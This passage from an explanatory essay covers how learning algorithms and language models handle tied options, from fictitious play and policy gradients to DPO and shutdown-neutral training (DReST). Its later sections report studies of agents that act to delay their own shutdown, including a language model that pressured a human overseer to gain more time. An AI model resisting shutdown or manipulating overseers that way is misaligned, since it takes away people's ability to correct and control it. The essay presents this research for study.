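Ties can also stop an algorithm. Markakis and Santorinaios (2026), in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, first consider a greedy version of fictitious play that moves each player's mixture towards a best reply by whatever amount reduces the gap most. In rock-paper-scissors, if both players start with rock, the best first step takes each to one third rock and two thirds paper. Paper and scissors are equally good against that mixture. If the tie-breaking rule chooses paper, moving further towards paper would widen the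 gap, so the best step is zero and the algorithm is stuck.

When Markakis and Santorinaios ran the algorithm on a computer, a rounding error broke the tie and kept the algorithm from getting stuck. The computed first step was 0.666666668 instead of exactly two thirds, which put slightly too much weight on paper and made scissors the only best reply. Their improved algorithm breaks ties deliberately by requiring every step to have a small minimum size.

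### Does the algorithm learn to mix?

Under fictitious play, each player's choices can have mixed frequencies over time, but players usually switch between pure strategies in ever longer runs. Fudenberg and Kreps doubt that this counts as learning a mixed equilibrium. In their version of Battle of the Sexes, two players earn something only if they make different choices. With certain initial beliefs, they make the same choice in every round and earn nothing, even though the frequencies of each player's choices approach the equilibrium proportions of 2/3 and 1/3. These beliefs rule out ties, so a better tie-breaking rule would not help.

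Random tie-breaking helps in some coordination games. Suppose two players each get 1 if they both choose A or both choose B. In the first round, one chooses A and the other chooses B. Each then copies the other's choice, so they mismatch again. Each has now seen the other play A once and B once, so the two choices are tied. If both return to their first choice, they can keep mismatching forever. If each tosses a coin whenever there is a tie, they have an even chance of matching at each tie, which comes every second round until they match. They then repeat that match indefinitely. Sela and Herreiner (1999), in *Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, prove a more general result for players who choose every tied best reply with positive probability. Players who remember the whole history coordinate with probability 1, but those who remember only the most recent rounds may fail to.

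Fudenberg and Kreps propose a stricter test, which requires the probabilities that players intend to use in each round to converge. They show that any Nash equilibrium can pass this test under some rule for forming beliefs and choosing among strategies with nearly equal payoffs. For mixed equilibria, however, players following their rules use the equilibrium probabilities unless the evidence against those probabilities becomes strong. Fudenberg and Kreps admit that the players do so "for no positive reason at all".

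One way to settle ties is to give each player a fresh private payoff shock in every round, as in Harsanyi's disturbed games. In two-player games with two strategies each and a single, mixed equilibrium, any learning process close enough to fictitious play then converges to that equilibrium with probability 1. At least in these small games, the shocks therefore explain how players could arrive at the equilibrium proportions as well as why they would keep to them.

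### Learning what each action is worth

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms keep no record of an opponent. They store an estimate of what each action is worth and adjust it after each trial. Suppose the estimates for actions A and B both start at zero, and after each trial the algorithm moves the estimate for the action it took halfway towards the payoff it received. Both actions always pay the same. Three common rules for choosing an action then behave as follows:

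| Rule | Both pay 1 | Both pay 0 | Both pay −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First-listed maximum** | Always A | Always A | A and B in turn |
| **Random maximum** | Whichever it tried first | Even odds every time | Each once in every two rounds |
| **Softmax, fixed temperature** | Probabilities approach 1/2 | Even odds every time | Probabilities approach 1/2 |

Suppose an algorithm starts with both payoff estimates at zero and always takes the action with the higher estimate. If both actions have a payoff of 1, the first trial raises one estimate above zero, and the algorithm never tries the other action or detects the tie. If both have a payoff of −1, each trial lowers the estimate for the action just taken below the other estimate, so the algorithm switches. Softmax applies the logit formula to the estimates, with a temperature that controls how often it takes an action with a lower estimate.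 It keeps trying both actions, so both estimates become accurate and the probabilities of taking each action even out.

A rational player would see the three columns as the same decision, because adding a constant to every payoff doesn't change how she ranks the actions. The algorithm behaves differently across the columns because its initial estimates stay at zero when the payoffs shift. Starting the estimates at 2 when both actions yield 1 has the same effect as starting them at 0 when both yield −1.

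Noise in payoffs can make a learning algorithm systematically favour one of two tied actions. Suppose A pays 0 or 2 with equal probability and B always pays 1. The algorithm tries each once, then always takes the action with the higher average payoff so far. B's average stays at 1. A's average fluctuates for as long as the algorithm keeps taking A, and the theory of random walks implies that it will eventually fall below 1. The algorithm then switches to B and never takes A again, so A's low average is never corrected. With probability 1 the algorithm ends up with the safe action, even though it isn't designed to avoid risk.

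### Payoffs that depend on the policy

A learner's payoffs may also depend on its policy, the set of probabilities with which it takes each action. For example, other drivers may cut in front of a self-driving car more often if they know that it is cautious. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study algorithms that learn the value of each action in such settings.

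One example is an old puzzle called Death in Damascus. A traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and survives if Death goes to the other city. Death can predict the traveller's probabilities but not which city a random choice will pick, and visits each city with the same probability as the traveller. Survival is worth 10. If the traveller stays in Damascus with probability d, staying is worth 10(1 − d) and fleeing is worth 10d. The two are equal only when d is 1/2, which is also the best policy, with an expected payoff of 5.

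Bell and colleagues call a policy ratifiable if every action it uses is optimal given the policy itself. Suppose an algorithm's estimates of the actions' values become accurate, and it eventually takes almost only the actions with the highest estimates. They prove that if such an algorithm's policy converges, the limit must be ratifiable. If the limiting policy used an inferior action, that action's estimate would end up below a better one's, and the algorithm would stop using it. In the coordination game where both players get 2 for matching on A and 1 for matching on B, if the opponent uses the same policy as the learner, the ratifiable policies are to choose A with probability 0, 1/3 or 1, which are the game's three symmetric equilibria.

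This theorem doesn't guarantee that the algorithm converges. An ε-greedy algorithm takes the action with the highest estimate except for a small probability ε of trying something else. Bell and colleagues assume that it always picks one action when estimates are tied, so it never mixes evenly and cannot converge in Death in Damascus. With ε at 0.01, the traveller goes to one city 99% of the time and so does Death, which gives an expected payoff of about 0.2, compared with 5 from mixing evenly.

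Softmax can do better if its temperature falls slowly. In a second version of the puzzle, meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0, and the only ratifiable policy is to choose Aleppo with probability 2/3. At temperature β, softmax chooses Aleppo with that probability when its estimated value is about 0.69β higher than Damascus's. As the temperature falls, smaller and smaller differences in the estimates produce the same probabilities, much as ever smaller private payoffs do in Harsanyi's model. In simulations by Bell and colleagues, softmax reliably found the ratifiable policy when the temperature fell slowly enough.

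The ε-greedy algorithm cannot achieve those proportions even as a long-run average. Bell and colleagues prove that if such an algorithm's action frequencies converge while ε shrinks to zero, every action that keeps a positive share must be worth the same when the algorithm always chooses it. Always going to Aleppo is worth 5 and always staying in Damascus is worth 0, so a lasting two-to-one split is impossible.

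Softmax also fails in some cases. Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three actions in which mixing evenly is the only ratifiable policy, but policies close to it tend to move further away. They prove that a wide class of algorithms, including softmax with a falling temperature, almost surely never converges there.

Ratifiable policies are not always good, either. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the first action is worth 10p and the second is worth 10p + 5, where p is the policy's probability of taking the first. Always taking the first action is worth 10, while always taking the second is worth only 5. But for any given p, the second action is worth 5 more than the first, so an algorithm that keeps exploring can converge only to always taking the second.

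### Reinforcing whatever comes first

Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities directly, without estimating what each action is worth. In a simple version with two actions, each has a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. After sampling an action that had probability p and receiving a payoff r, the algorithm adds

0.5 × r × (1 − p)

to that action's score and subtracts the same amount from the other's. The 0.5 is the learning rate.

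Suppose both actions have a payoff of 1 and start with equal scores. The first sample raises the sampled action's score by 0.25 and lowers the other's by 0.25, which increases the sampled action's probability from 0.50 to 0.62. This increase doesn't reflect any advantage, because the other action would have given the same payoff.

The expected change is zero. If A has probability p, sampling it raises the difference between the scores by 1 − p, and sampling B lowers it by p. The average change is p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p, which is zero for every p. An algorithm that used this average instead of single samples would never move. But each sample makes the same action more likely next time, so long runs are common:

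| Samples so far, all of the same action | Its probability afterwards | Chance of such a run | Chance with a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 62% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 27% | 6% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 13% | 0.2% |

If training stops after such a run, the final policy strongly favours one of two equally good actions. If the learning rate shrinks in proportion to 1/t, the probability settles at a value that differs between training runs. With a constant learning rate, the algorithm will eventually sample the neglected action, and the scores can swing back, though this may take a very long time.

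Adding a constant to both payoffs again changes what the algorithm does:

| Payoff from either action | Probability of the sampled action after one step |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.993 |

At a payoff of 0, nothing ever moves. At 10, a single sample almost settles the matter.

Programmers commonly subtract a baseline, such as the average payoff so far, from the payoff. If the baseline is exactly 1, an action that pays 1 leaves the policy where it started. If the baseline is instead an average that starts at zero, the first sample moves the probability of the sampled action to 0.62. The baseline then rises to 1 and learning stops, so the final policy favors whichever action the algorithm happened to sample first.

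### Models that fit the data equally well

Ties also arise when an algorithm selects a whole model. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are inputs and w₁ and w₂ are adjustable weights. In every training example, both inputs are 1 and the correct answer is 2. Any pair of weights that adds up to 2 fits the data perfectly, so infinitely many models tie for the lowest training loss (error on the training data).

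Gradient descent repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Here the loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 2)², which responds equally to both weights, so every step changes them by the same amount and the difference between them stays constant. The starting point therefore determines which of the tied models the algorithm finds:

| Starting weights | Final weights | Prediction if both inputs are 1 | If only x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0 | If only x₂ is 1 and x₁ is 0 |
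|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (2, −2) | (3, −1) | 2 | 3 | −1 |

The two models are indistinguishable on the training data and disagree as soon as the inputs differ from each other.

The result also depends on how the programmer represents the data. If the data table lists x₁ twice, gradient descent starting from zero gives each of the three columns a weight of 2/3, so x₁ has a total weight of 4/3 and x₂ only 2/3. The extra column adds no information, but it increases the model's reliance on x₁, much as a clone increases the probability of a strategy under logit response. Recording x₁ in units half as large, so that its value in the training data is 2, also makes the model rely on it more.

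A programmer can break the tie deliberately by adding a small penalty for large weights. With a penalty of 0.01 × (w₁² + w₂²), the total is lowest at about (0.995, 0.995), which the algorithm reaches from any starting point. The models no longer tie because the penalty changes what the algorithm minimises, much as a private payoff in Harsanyi's model changes what a player maximises.

Large neural networks have far more weights than this, and several studies have found that training runs with nearly equal test results can produce models that behave differently on other inputs. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the random starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. Accuracy on ordinary test sentences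 was always between 83.6% and 84.8%. On pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", it ranged from 0% to 66%.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this problem underspecification. They found it in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and the prediction of patients' health. In image recognition, for example, changing only the random seed hardly affected accuracy on ordinary test images but affected it more on some kinds of distorted images.

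Different seeds can also produce similar models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) compared 50 training runs of small language models, with ten seeds for each of five sizes. Apart from a few outliers, the runs developed very similarly. These models learned from a large and varied body of text, whereas few of BERT's training sentences in the earlier study would penalise a model for ignoring word order. A seed has most influence on cases the training data leave open, and a test drawn from the same data is unlikely to contain many of them.

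## What do trained AI systems do when options are tied?

A language model such as Claude or GPT writes text one token (a word or part of one) at a time. At each step the network gives every possible next token a probability, and a separate program, the sampler, draws one of them. Suppose a user asks the model to choose A or B, and the network gives A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3. The sampler's temperature, T, also affects how often the model answers A. The sampler raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of zero, it takes the most likely token.

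| Temperature | Probability of answering A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 84% |
| 1 | 70% |
| 2 | 60% |

A model may always answer A even if it gives A only a slightly higher probability than the other answer, because it is sampled at a low temperature. If the network gave both answers exactly the same probability, any temperature above zero would produce an even split.

Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning usually determines the answer, so chance affects the choice mainly by changing what the model writes in its reasoning. The model may also state a policy there, such as choosing at random, but not follow it.

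### The first option on the list

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had six current models play matching pennies for imaginary prizes. In the basic version, the winner got $200 and the loser $100. The prompt described a single choice against another participant, listed what both would earn in every case, and labelled the options with letters such as J and F. It didn't mention randomising. Twelve versions of the prompt varied the letters and the order of the options, and every reply came from a new conversation.

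All six models reasoned before answering. Gemma, Qwen and Nemotron, whose weights are public, each gave 480 replies in each role, and the three commercial models each gave 120. They chose the first-listed option this often:

| Model | As player 1, who wants to match | As player 2, who wants to mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 4 31B** | 100% | 89% |
| **Qwen3.8 27B** | 99% | 65% |
| **Nemotron 3.5 Lightning** | 100% | 100% |
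| **Claude Haiku 5.5** | 99% | 92% |
| **GPT-6 Luna** | 98% | 83% |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | 99% | 58% |

Every model's overall average as player 1 was close to the equilibrium's 50% because each option came first in half the prompts. But the models weren't mixing, since almost every reply to a given prompt was the same. This wasn't apparent from their reasoning. Qwen, for example, used a word such as "arbitrary" in 98.5% of its replies as player 1, although the order of the options predicted nearly all of its choices.

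An opponent who couldn't see the order would face roughly the equilibrium probabilities. The order works like the private mood that Osborne and Rubinstein considered, which determines a player's choice without changing her payoffs. An opponent who knew the order could win nearly every round against player 1.

When Foster told the three public models to answer immediately, without reasoning, the letters used to label the options also affected choices. Across all versions of the game, Nemotron chose an option 48 percentage points more often when its label was Z than when it was W. Gemma still favoured the first-listed option, choosing it 78% of the time.

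### Asking for a random choice

Models also have strong favourites when a prompt explicitly asks for a random choice. Jang, Lee and Kim (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, made 200 separate requests of each kind to one model:

| Request | Most common answer | Its share | Share under uniform choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whole number from 1 to 10** | 7 | 97% | 10% |
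| **Whole number from 1 to 100** | 42 | 78% | 1% |
| **Letter of the alphabet** | G | 47% | 4% |
| **Coin flip** | Heads | 85% | 50% |

With an added instruction not to pick 42, the model chose 37 in 52% of its replies. Models from five other families also chose some numbers between 1 and 100 more often than others, though not always the same ones.

A low temperature can't fully explain such results, though it could exaggerate them. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) measured each model's entire probability distribution instead of counting sampled answers. It compared 15 base models, trained only to predict text, with versions further trained to follow instructions. In all 15 pairs, the further training made the distribution less uniform. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, had also found base models closer to uniform.

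According to the review *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026), a model that has read that a coin lands heads 70% of the time will correctly repeat the figure, but its internal probabilities for heads and tails don't match it. This mismatch doesn't come from misunderstanding probability.

Foster tested the same ability by giving the models a distribution to follow, with no opponent or prizes. The prompt asked the model to choose one letter with a stated probability and the other letter otherwise. With reasoning, the models chose the first of these letters this often:

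| Stated probability | Gemma | Qwen | Nemotron | Haiku | Luna | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1/4** | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| **1/3** | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| **1/2** | 70% | 77% | 90% | 63% | 84% | 51% |
| **2/3** | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

*Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) had found the same jump, with models almost always giving whichever answer was meant to be even slightly more likely. When the requested probability is one half, neither answer is more likely, and other influences determine the choice. Gemini gave the named letter 35% of the time when the prompt listed it first and 67% when the prompt listed it second, which combine to a seemingly accurate 51%.

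Raising the temperature didn't solve the problem. When Gemma answered without reasoning, it chose the more likely letter in all 23,040 trials with unequal probabilities, at six temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5. A higher temperature moves any pair of probabilities towards one half, and nothing makes them stop at one third.

Showing a model its earlier choices improves the averages without making the choices random. Foster had each model make ten decisions in a row with a record of the previous ones. When the stated probability was one half, all 48 of Gemma's sequences contained each letter exactly five times. A fair coin would do that in about 12 sequences out of 48. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) likewise reports that models do better when they produce many numbers in one reply, and attributes this to the earlier numbers being visible to them. Requesting a hundred coin flips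 at once therefore tests something different from making a hundred separate requests.

Foster then offered the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. In the task with stated probabilities, they nearly always used it, and their errors fell to about the level that chance alone would produce. Haiku's average error, for example, fell from 16.8 percentage points to 2.1.

### Games with unequal prizes

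In the game itself, a player must also work out which probabilities to use. Foster raised player 1's prize for matching on one option, Top, from two to four and then eight times the base prize. The highest prize gives the same payoff ratios as Goeree and Holt's 320-cent game, where 96% of people chose Top. The six models chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies, while the equilibrium probability is 50%.

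In equilibrium, player 2 chooses Left 12.5% of the time at the highest prize. With a base prize of $100, how often the models chose Left ranged from 0% for Gemini to 47% for Nemotron, which mostly took the first option listed. Gemini's strategy would still do well against these models because they nearly always play Top as player 1.

Foster read 68 of the replies in full. In every sampled reply from Gemma and Qwen, the model correctly worked out the equilibrium and then argued for a single option. In one, Gemma wrote that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, then added "But since I have to pick one" and chose Top. Some replies treated the option with the larger equilibrium probability as better, although the two are equally good in equilibrium.

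Other replies settled a tie in the way Megiddo would call friendly. In five of the Gemma replies as player 2, the model assumed that player 1 would make the best response to its choice, which would leave player 2 with $100 either way. It then chose Left because the two players' combined earnings would be higher, at $900 for the highest prize compared with $300 for Right. The assumption doesn't fit a game in which both players choose at once, but if it held, player 2's two choices would be tied.

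Gemini's replies don't fit the idea that a mixture represents players' accurate beliefs about each other. As player 1, it usually judged that player 2 would choose Left often enough to make Top worthwhile. As player 2, it predicted that player 1 would go for the large prize, so it chose Right. If player 2 reasons this way, player 1 should choose Bottom. Gemini also named Goeree or Holt in its reasoning in 27% of its replies as player 1 at the highest prize, so part of its resemblance to people may come from descriptions of the experiment in its training data.

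A random-number tool helps in the game only if the model judges randomising worthwhile. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025) had already separated this judgement from the ability to randomise by giving models ready-made random options. In Foster's game, Haiku used the tool almost every time and came close to equilibrium. Gemma used it in 98% of its decisions when the prizes were symmetric but in only 7% when player 1's prize was larger. It thus randomised mainly when the prizes gave no obvious reason to favour either option. An opponent who had studied earlier replies could still earn about 4% to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff against Gemma, Qwen, Nemotron and Gemini. Against Haiku and Luna, any such gain was too small to detect.

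### Pairs that raters find equal

Developers train models partly on human judgements. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and say which is better, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the winner. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method, requires a winner and a loser in every pair. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) explains that developers therefore usually discard pairs that raters judge equal.

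If raters must pick a winner between equally good answers, their arbitrary choices enter the training data. Suppose that in each of 20 such pairs, one answer contains a bulleted list, and the raters choose effectively at random. There is about a 2% chance that they pick the answer with the list at least 15 times. But among a hundred unrelated features of style, we would expect about two to be picked that often by chance.

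Training can greatly magnify such a pattern. If answers with lists win 15 times out of 20, their odds of winning are three to one. Trained all the way to the minimum of its loss on these pairs alone, DPO would multiply the model's odds of using a list by

3^(1/β),

where β controls how strongly the method holds the model to its starting point. At β = 0.1, a common setting, that is about 59,000. A model that had used lists half the time would then use them practically always. Real training normally stops long before this point, and other data may correct the pattern. But the example shows how a coin toss by a rater can become a firm habit in the model. If many raters judged the same pairs independently, their arbitrary choices would tend to cancel out.

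This mechanism may contribute to instruction-trained models picking some numbers more often than others, but nobody has shown that it does. Yang and Zhang suggest another cause: developers reward models for solving problems with one correct answer, which trains them not to spread probability over several answers.

Some variants of DPO can learn from ties. They use statistical models such as Rao and Kupper's 1967 model, in which a rater names a winner only when the difference is clear enough. Two equally good answers might each win a third of the time and tie otherwise. Training on a tie pulls the two answers' scores together. In tests on translation and summarisation, adding ties to the training data made the results worse for ordinary DPO but not for these variants.

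Two answers can have equal scores but different probabilities. In direct preference optimization (DPO), an answer's score depends on how much more likely training has made it. If the model began by giving one answer nine times as often as another, and then learned perfectly that the two are tied, it would still give the first answer nine times as often.

A more ambitious idea, so far untested, is to train the model to choose evenly between equally good options. Developers could ask it to put words in a random order and reward it for a nearly uniform spread over many attempts. They could also train it to give two answers equal probability whenever raters find them equally good. The aim is to remove accidental preferences that raters never notice. But the way a model orders words might be little evidence of its preferences in other tasks, and it could pass such tests by learning to randomise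 only when asked. Giving equally rated answers equal probability would also favour answers with many paraphrases, since each paraphrase would get its own share, much as logit response favours strategies that have clones.

### Why indifference to shutdown isn't enough

An agent with a goal may resist shutdown because it can usually achieve more by continuing to run. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, propose training agents to have no preference about when shutdown happens and to choose at random between earlier and later shutdown.

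Ordinary indifference can't keep an agent from having a reason to delay shutdown, because any improvement to one option breaks the tie. Suppose an agent whose task is to make money is indifferent between an early shutdown and a late one with $1. It will then prefer a late shutdown with $2 to the early one, so it has a reason to delay.

Thornley and colleagues therefore want a lack of preference that survives such improvements, like that of a person who is torn between two careers and stays torn when one offers a small bonus. They define a trajectory as a complete course of events up to shutdown, and call their condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). The agent should prefer $2 to $1 if shutdown comes at the same time in both cases, but have no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

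Under a behavioural definition of preference, an agent prefers one option to another if it would always choose it, and lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose each. This definition, unlike Savage's test with a small bonus, would count any model that always takes the first option listed as having a preference, even though changing the order would reverse that preference.

### A reward for varying the choice

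Thornley and colleagues tested the idea in gridworlds, small grids in which an agent moves around collecting coins. In their main example, a run lasts four steps unless the agent presses a button that adds four more. The best coin within reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one.

The agent goes through the same grid 64 times in a series. In run i, its reward for collecting a coin of value c is

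λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, which the researchers set to 0.9, a is the number of earlier runs in the series with the same length as this one, and k is the number of possible lengths. m is the most the agent could collect in a run of this length, so a perfect short run and a perfect long run start out equally valuable. They call this formula Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST.

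After ten long runs in a row, the multiplier for a perfect eleventh run is 0.59 if that run is long and 1.69 if it is short. The agent would do best by alternating, but it can't remember its earlier choices or tell which run it is in, so it can only set a probability of pressing the button. If it collects the best coin every time, always choosing the same length earns a total of about 18.8 over 64 runs, while choosing each length with probability one half earns an average total of about 66.9.

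The agent therefore does strictly better by mixing, like a poker player whose opponents learn her habits. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy that maximises the expected total randomises evenly over lengths and collects as much as possible at each length.

They measure the first property, neutrality, by the entropy of the probabilities of the different lengths:

−Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l).

With two lengths, an even split scores 1, a split of 90% to 10% scores 0.47, and always choosing the same length scores 0. The second property, usefulness, is the fraction of coins the agent collects out of those available in a run of the length it chose. An agent that collects 2 of the 2 available coins in short runs and 3 of 3 in long runs has a usefulness of 1.

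After 131,072 runs each, ten agents with this reward and ten with an ordinary reward had these average scores:

| | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary reward** | 0.199 | 0.936 |
| **DReST** | 0.995 | 0.900 |

The ordinary agents pressed the button almost every time, and the DReST agents pressed it about half the time. Both kinds took about the same time to learn to collect coins.

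Because m may be unknown in a realistic task, Thornley and colleagues left it out and trained agents on a grid with two coins. One coin was worth 1, and the other, reached with a different run length, was worth anything from 0.01 to 100. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10, but an agent can score 0.5 with a split of about 89% to 11%. Each agent trained with only one value for the second coin, so this test doesn't show how a single agent would react if one of its options improved.

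### Larger agents and language models

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 others. Two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, gave these results:

| | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| **PPO, ordinary reward** | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| **PPO, DReST** | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| **A2C, ordinary reward** | 0.00 | 0.64 |
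| **A2C, DReST** | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The ordinary agents did better than the DReST agents on the training grids but worse on the new ones. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

They also trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 written scenarios. In one, the model has to write a policy memo and can either finish on the normal schedule with a score of 7 or 6, or request more time and score 10 or 8. The desired behaviour is to choose the 7 and the 10 equally often. On 500 new scenarios, training reduced Qwen's average probability of choosing a longer run from 0.995 to 0.487 and Llama's from 0.789 to 0.502. Both almost never chose the worse option of either length. Because the scores differed between scenarios, this is better evidence than the coin experiment that the lack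 of preference persists when one side is improved.

Cullen and colleagues read these probabilities directly from the networks rather than sampling answers. At a temperature of zero, the same models would give one fixed answer to each prompt. Foster's experiments suggest that models that reason before answering might settle firmly on one length, so the result may not apply to them.

### Would neutral agents allow shutdown?

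Thornley and colleagues do not expect an agent that chooses evenly between short and long runs to resist shutdown half the time. Resisting normally uses resources and only changes the probability of each length. Someone content to let a coin decide between two options has no reason to spend money on biasing the coin. For the same reason, the researchers expect a capable agent with no preference between lengths not to spend resources on changing when shutdown happens.

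The later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* tests this prediction. In one scenario, a model drafting a speech can leave the time of shutdown alone or act to make a late shutdown more likely:

| | Chance of early shutdown | Score if early | Score if late | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Leave it alone** | 60% | 4 | 9 | 6.0 |
| **Act to delay** | 30% | 3 | 8 | 6.5 |

Acting raises the expected score but lowers the score for each possible shutdown time, so a model that maximised expected score would act and a neutral one would not. Across 500 such prompts, training reduced Qwen's average probability of acting from 0.62 to 0.30 and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. After training, acting was almost never the more likely choice.

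Neither model had trained on choices of this kind, so the drop supports the prediction. But the theory requires a probability of zero, and both models remain well above that. Llama also became reluctant to act in a control test where acting would have raised its score at every shutdown time, which suggests that it had partly learned to avoid influencing shutdown at all. In an earlier experiment, a smaller Llama model influenced a human overseer to gain more time in 91% of cases before training and 47% after.

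In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that neutrality makes agents much less effective and that the measure of usefulness doesn't reflect the loss. Suppose the best coin is worth 2 in a short run and 4 in a long one. An agent that always presses the button gets 4, while a neutral agent gets 3 on average, yet both have a usefulness of 1. If the later coin were worth 100, they would get 100 and 51. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who refuses to pay taxes because he will be richer for not paying, whether or not he goes to jail. This reasoning ignores how refusing affects his chance of going to jail, just as the agent ignores how its choice affects how long it can work.

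Cullen and colleagues chose the measure knowing that it leaves this out. An agent that maximised its total coins would always choose the longer run, which is the preference they are trying to remove. They expect the loss to be smaller outside gridworlds, because a neutral agent would still work as well as it could, treating the time of shutdown as something it can't change. They haven't yet measured how much such an agent achieves overall. The loss would be greatest in tasks where extra time is very valuable and easy for the agent to get.

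Thornley and colleagues also consider whether neutrality might be as hard to instil reliably as good goals are, which would make it a poor safeguard against an agent with bad goals. They argue that trainers can reward neutrality accurately because the length of a run is easy to observe, whereas it is often hard to judge whether a complicated action was good. Neutrality is also a simple rule, which may help an agent apply it in new situations. Cullen and colleagues plan to test this by comparing how well neutrality and other trained conditions carry over to unfamiliar settings.

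## Does a rational-agent model describe how learned systems choose?

Calling an agent neutral about when it shuts down describes it in terms of preferences. A rational-agent model goes further and treats a system as choosing whatever maximises its expected utility, given its beliefs. Utility is a number that represents how much the system wants an outcome, like a payoff in a game.

Someone who applies this model to a learned system (one whose behaviour comes from training) may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that some utility function fits the choices the system has already made. A stronger claim is that this function also predicts new choices. The strongest is that the system chooses by computing something like this function. The two weaker claims could both be true of a system that only looks up stored answers in a long table and computes no utilities.

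### Indifference can explain anything

The AI researcher Richard Ngo has pointed out that even the weakest claim may rule out no behaviour. An agent that is indifferent between two options can rationally take either, so if its utility function gives every outcome the same number, anything it does counts as coherent. Ngo doubts that an advanced AI would be indifferent to most of what it does. But a definition of coherence that excludes "too much" indifference is partly subjective, because somebody has to decide how much is too much.

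Training may never give a system a reason to distinguish between many of the outcomes it could bring about, so those outcomes may tie. The familiar argument that payoffs almost never tie assumes they are drawn at random, and training is not a random draw.

A better reply is to restrict the utility function in advance. Danan imagines a shopper who always takes the bundle with more goods in total and, when the totals are equal, the one with more of good 1. She may care about both the total and good 1, only about the total, or about neither. Danan assumes that a tiny change to a bundle never reverses a strict preference, and that every bundle has a better one close by. The first assumption rules out a strict preference for more of good 1 when totals are equal, because even the tiniest addition to the other bundle reverses her choice. The second rules out indifference between all bundles, so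 she must care only about the total.

Similar restrictions can make the model testable for an AI system. Suppose one makes these four choices:

| Options, in the order offered | Choice |
|---|---|
| A, B | A |
| B, C | B |
| C, A | C |
| A, B plus one cent | A |

If the first three choices maximise utility, A is at least as good as B, B is at least as good as C, and C is at least as good as A. A, B and C must then be equally good, so the choices are consistent with indifference. If the system also always prefers more money to less, B plus a cent is better than B and therefore better than A. But the system chooses A over B plus a cent, so no utility function that increases with money fits all four choices.

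The test also depends on what counts as the same option. This system took the first option every time. A utility function could fit that behavior if it treated an option's position as part of the outcome and valued being listed first at more than a cent. Allowing such distinctions between options makes it easier to find a utility function that fits, so finding one is less informative.

### Fitting utilities to language models

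Language models often give different answers to the same question, so a test that allows no errors would reject nearly all of them. Researchers instead use random-utility models, in which an option's utility varies from one choice to the next. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted such a model to 23 language models. They described 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked each model which of two it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times with the two outcomes in each order.

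Their random-utility model gives each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities, with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. If both variances are 1/2, a difference of 1 between the means makes the model choose x 84% of the time, and a difference of 2 makes it choose x 98% of the time. Two outcomes tie when their means are equal, and the model then chooses each half the time.

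The fit improved steadily with the size of the language model, even on pairs that Mazeika and colleagues had not used for fitting. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle like the one with A, B and C above. These results are good evidence that the utilities predict further answers to the same questionnaire.

Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. They then trained linear probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity. In larger models, the probes recovered the utilities almost as well as the fitted utility model did. A successful probe shows that the network contains the information, but the network may not use it to choose.

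### When the answer flips with the order

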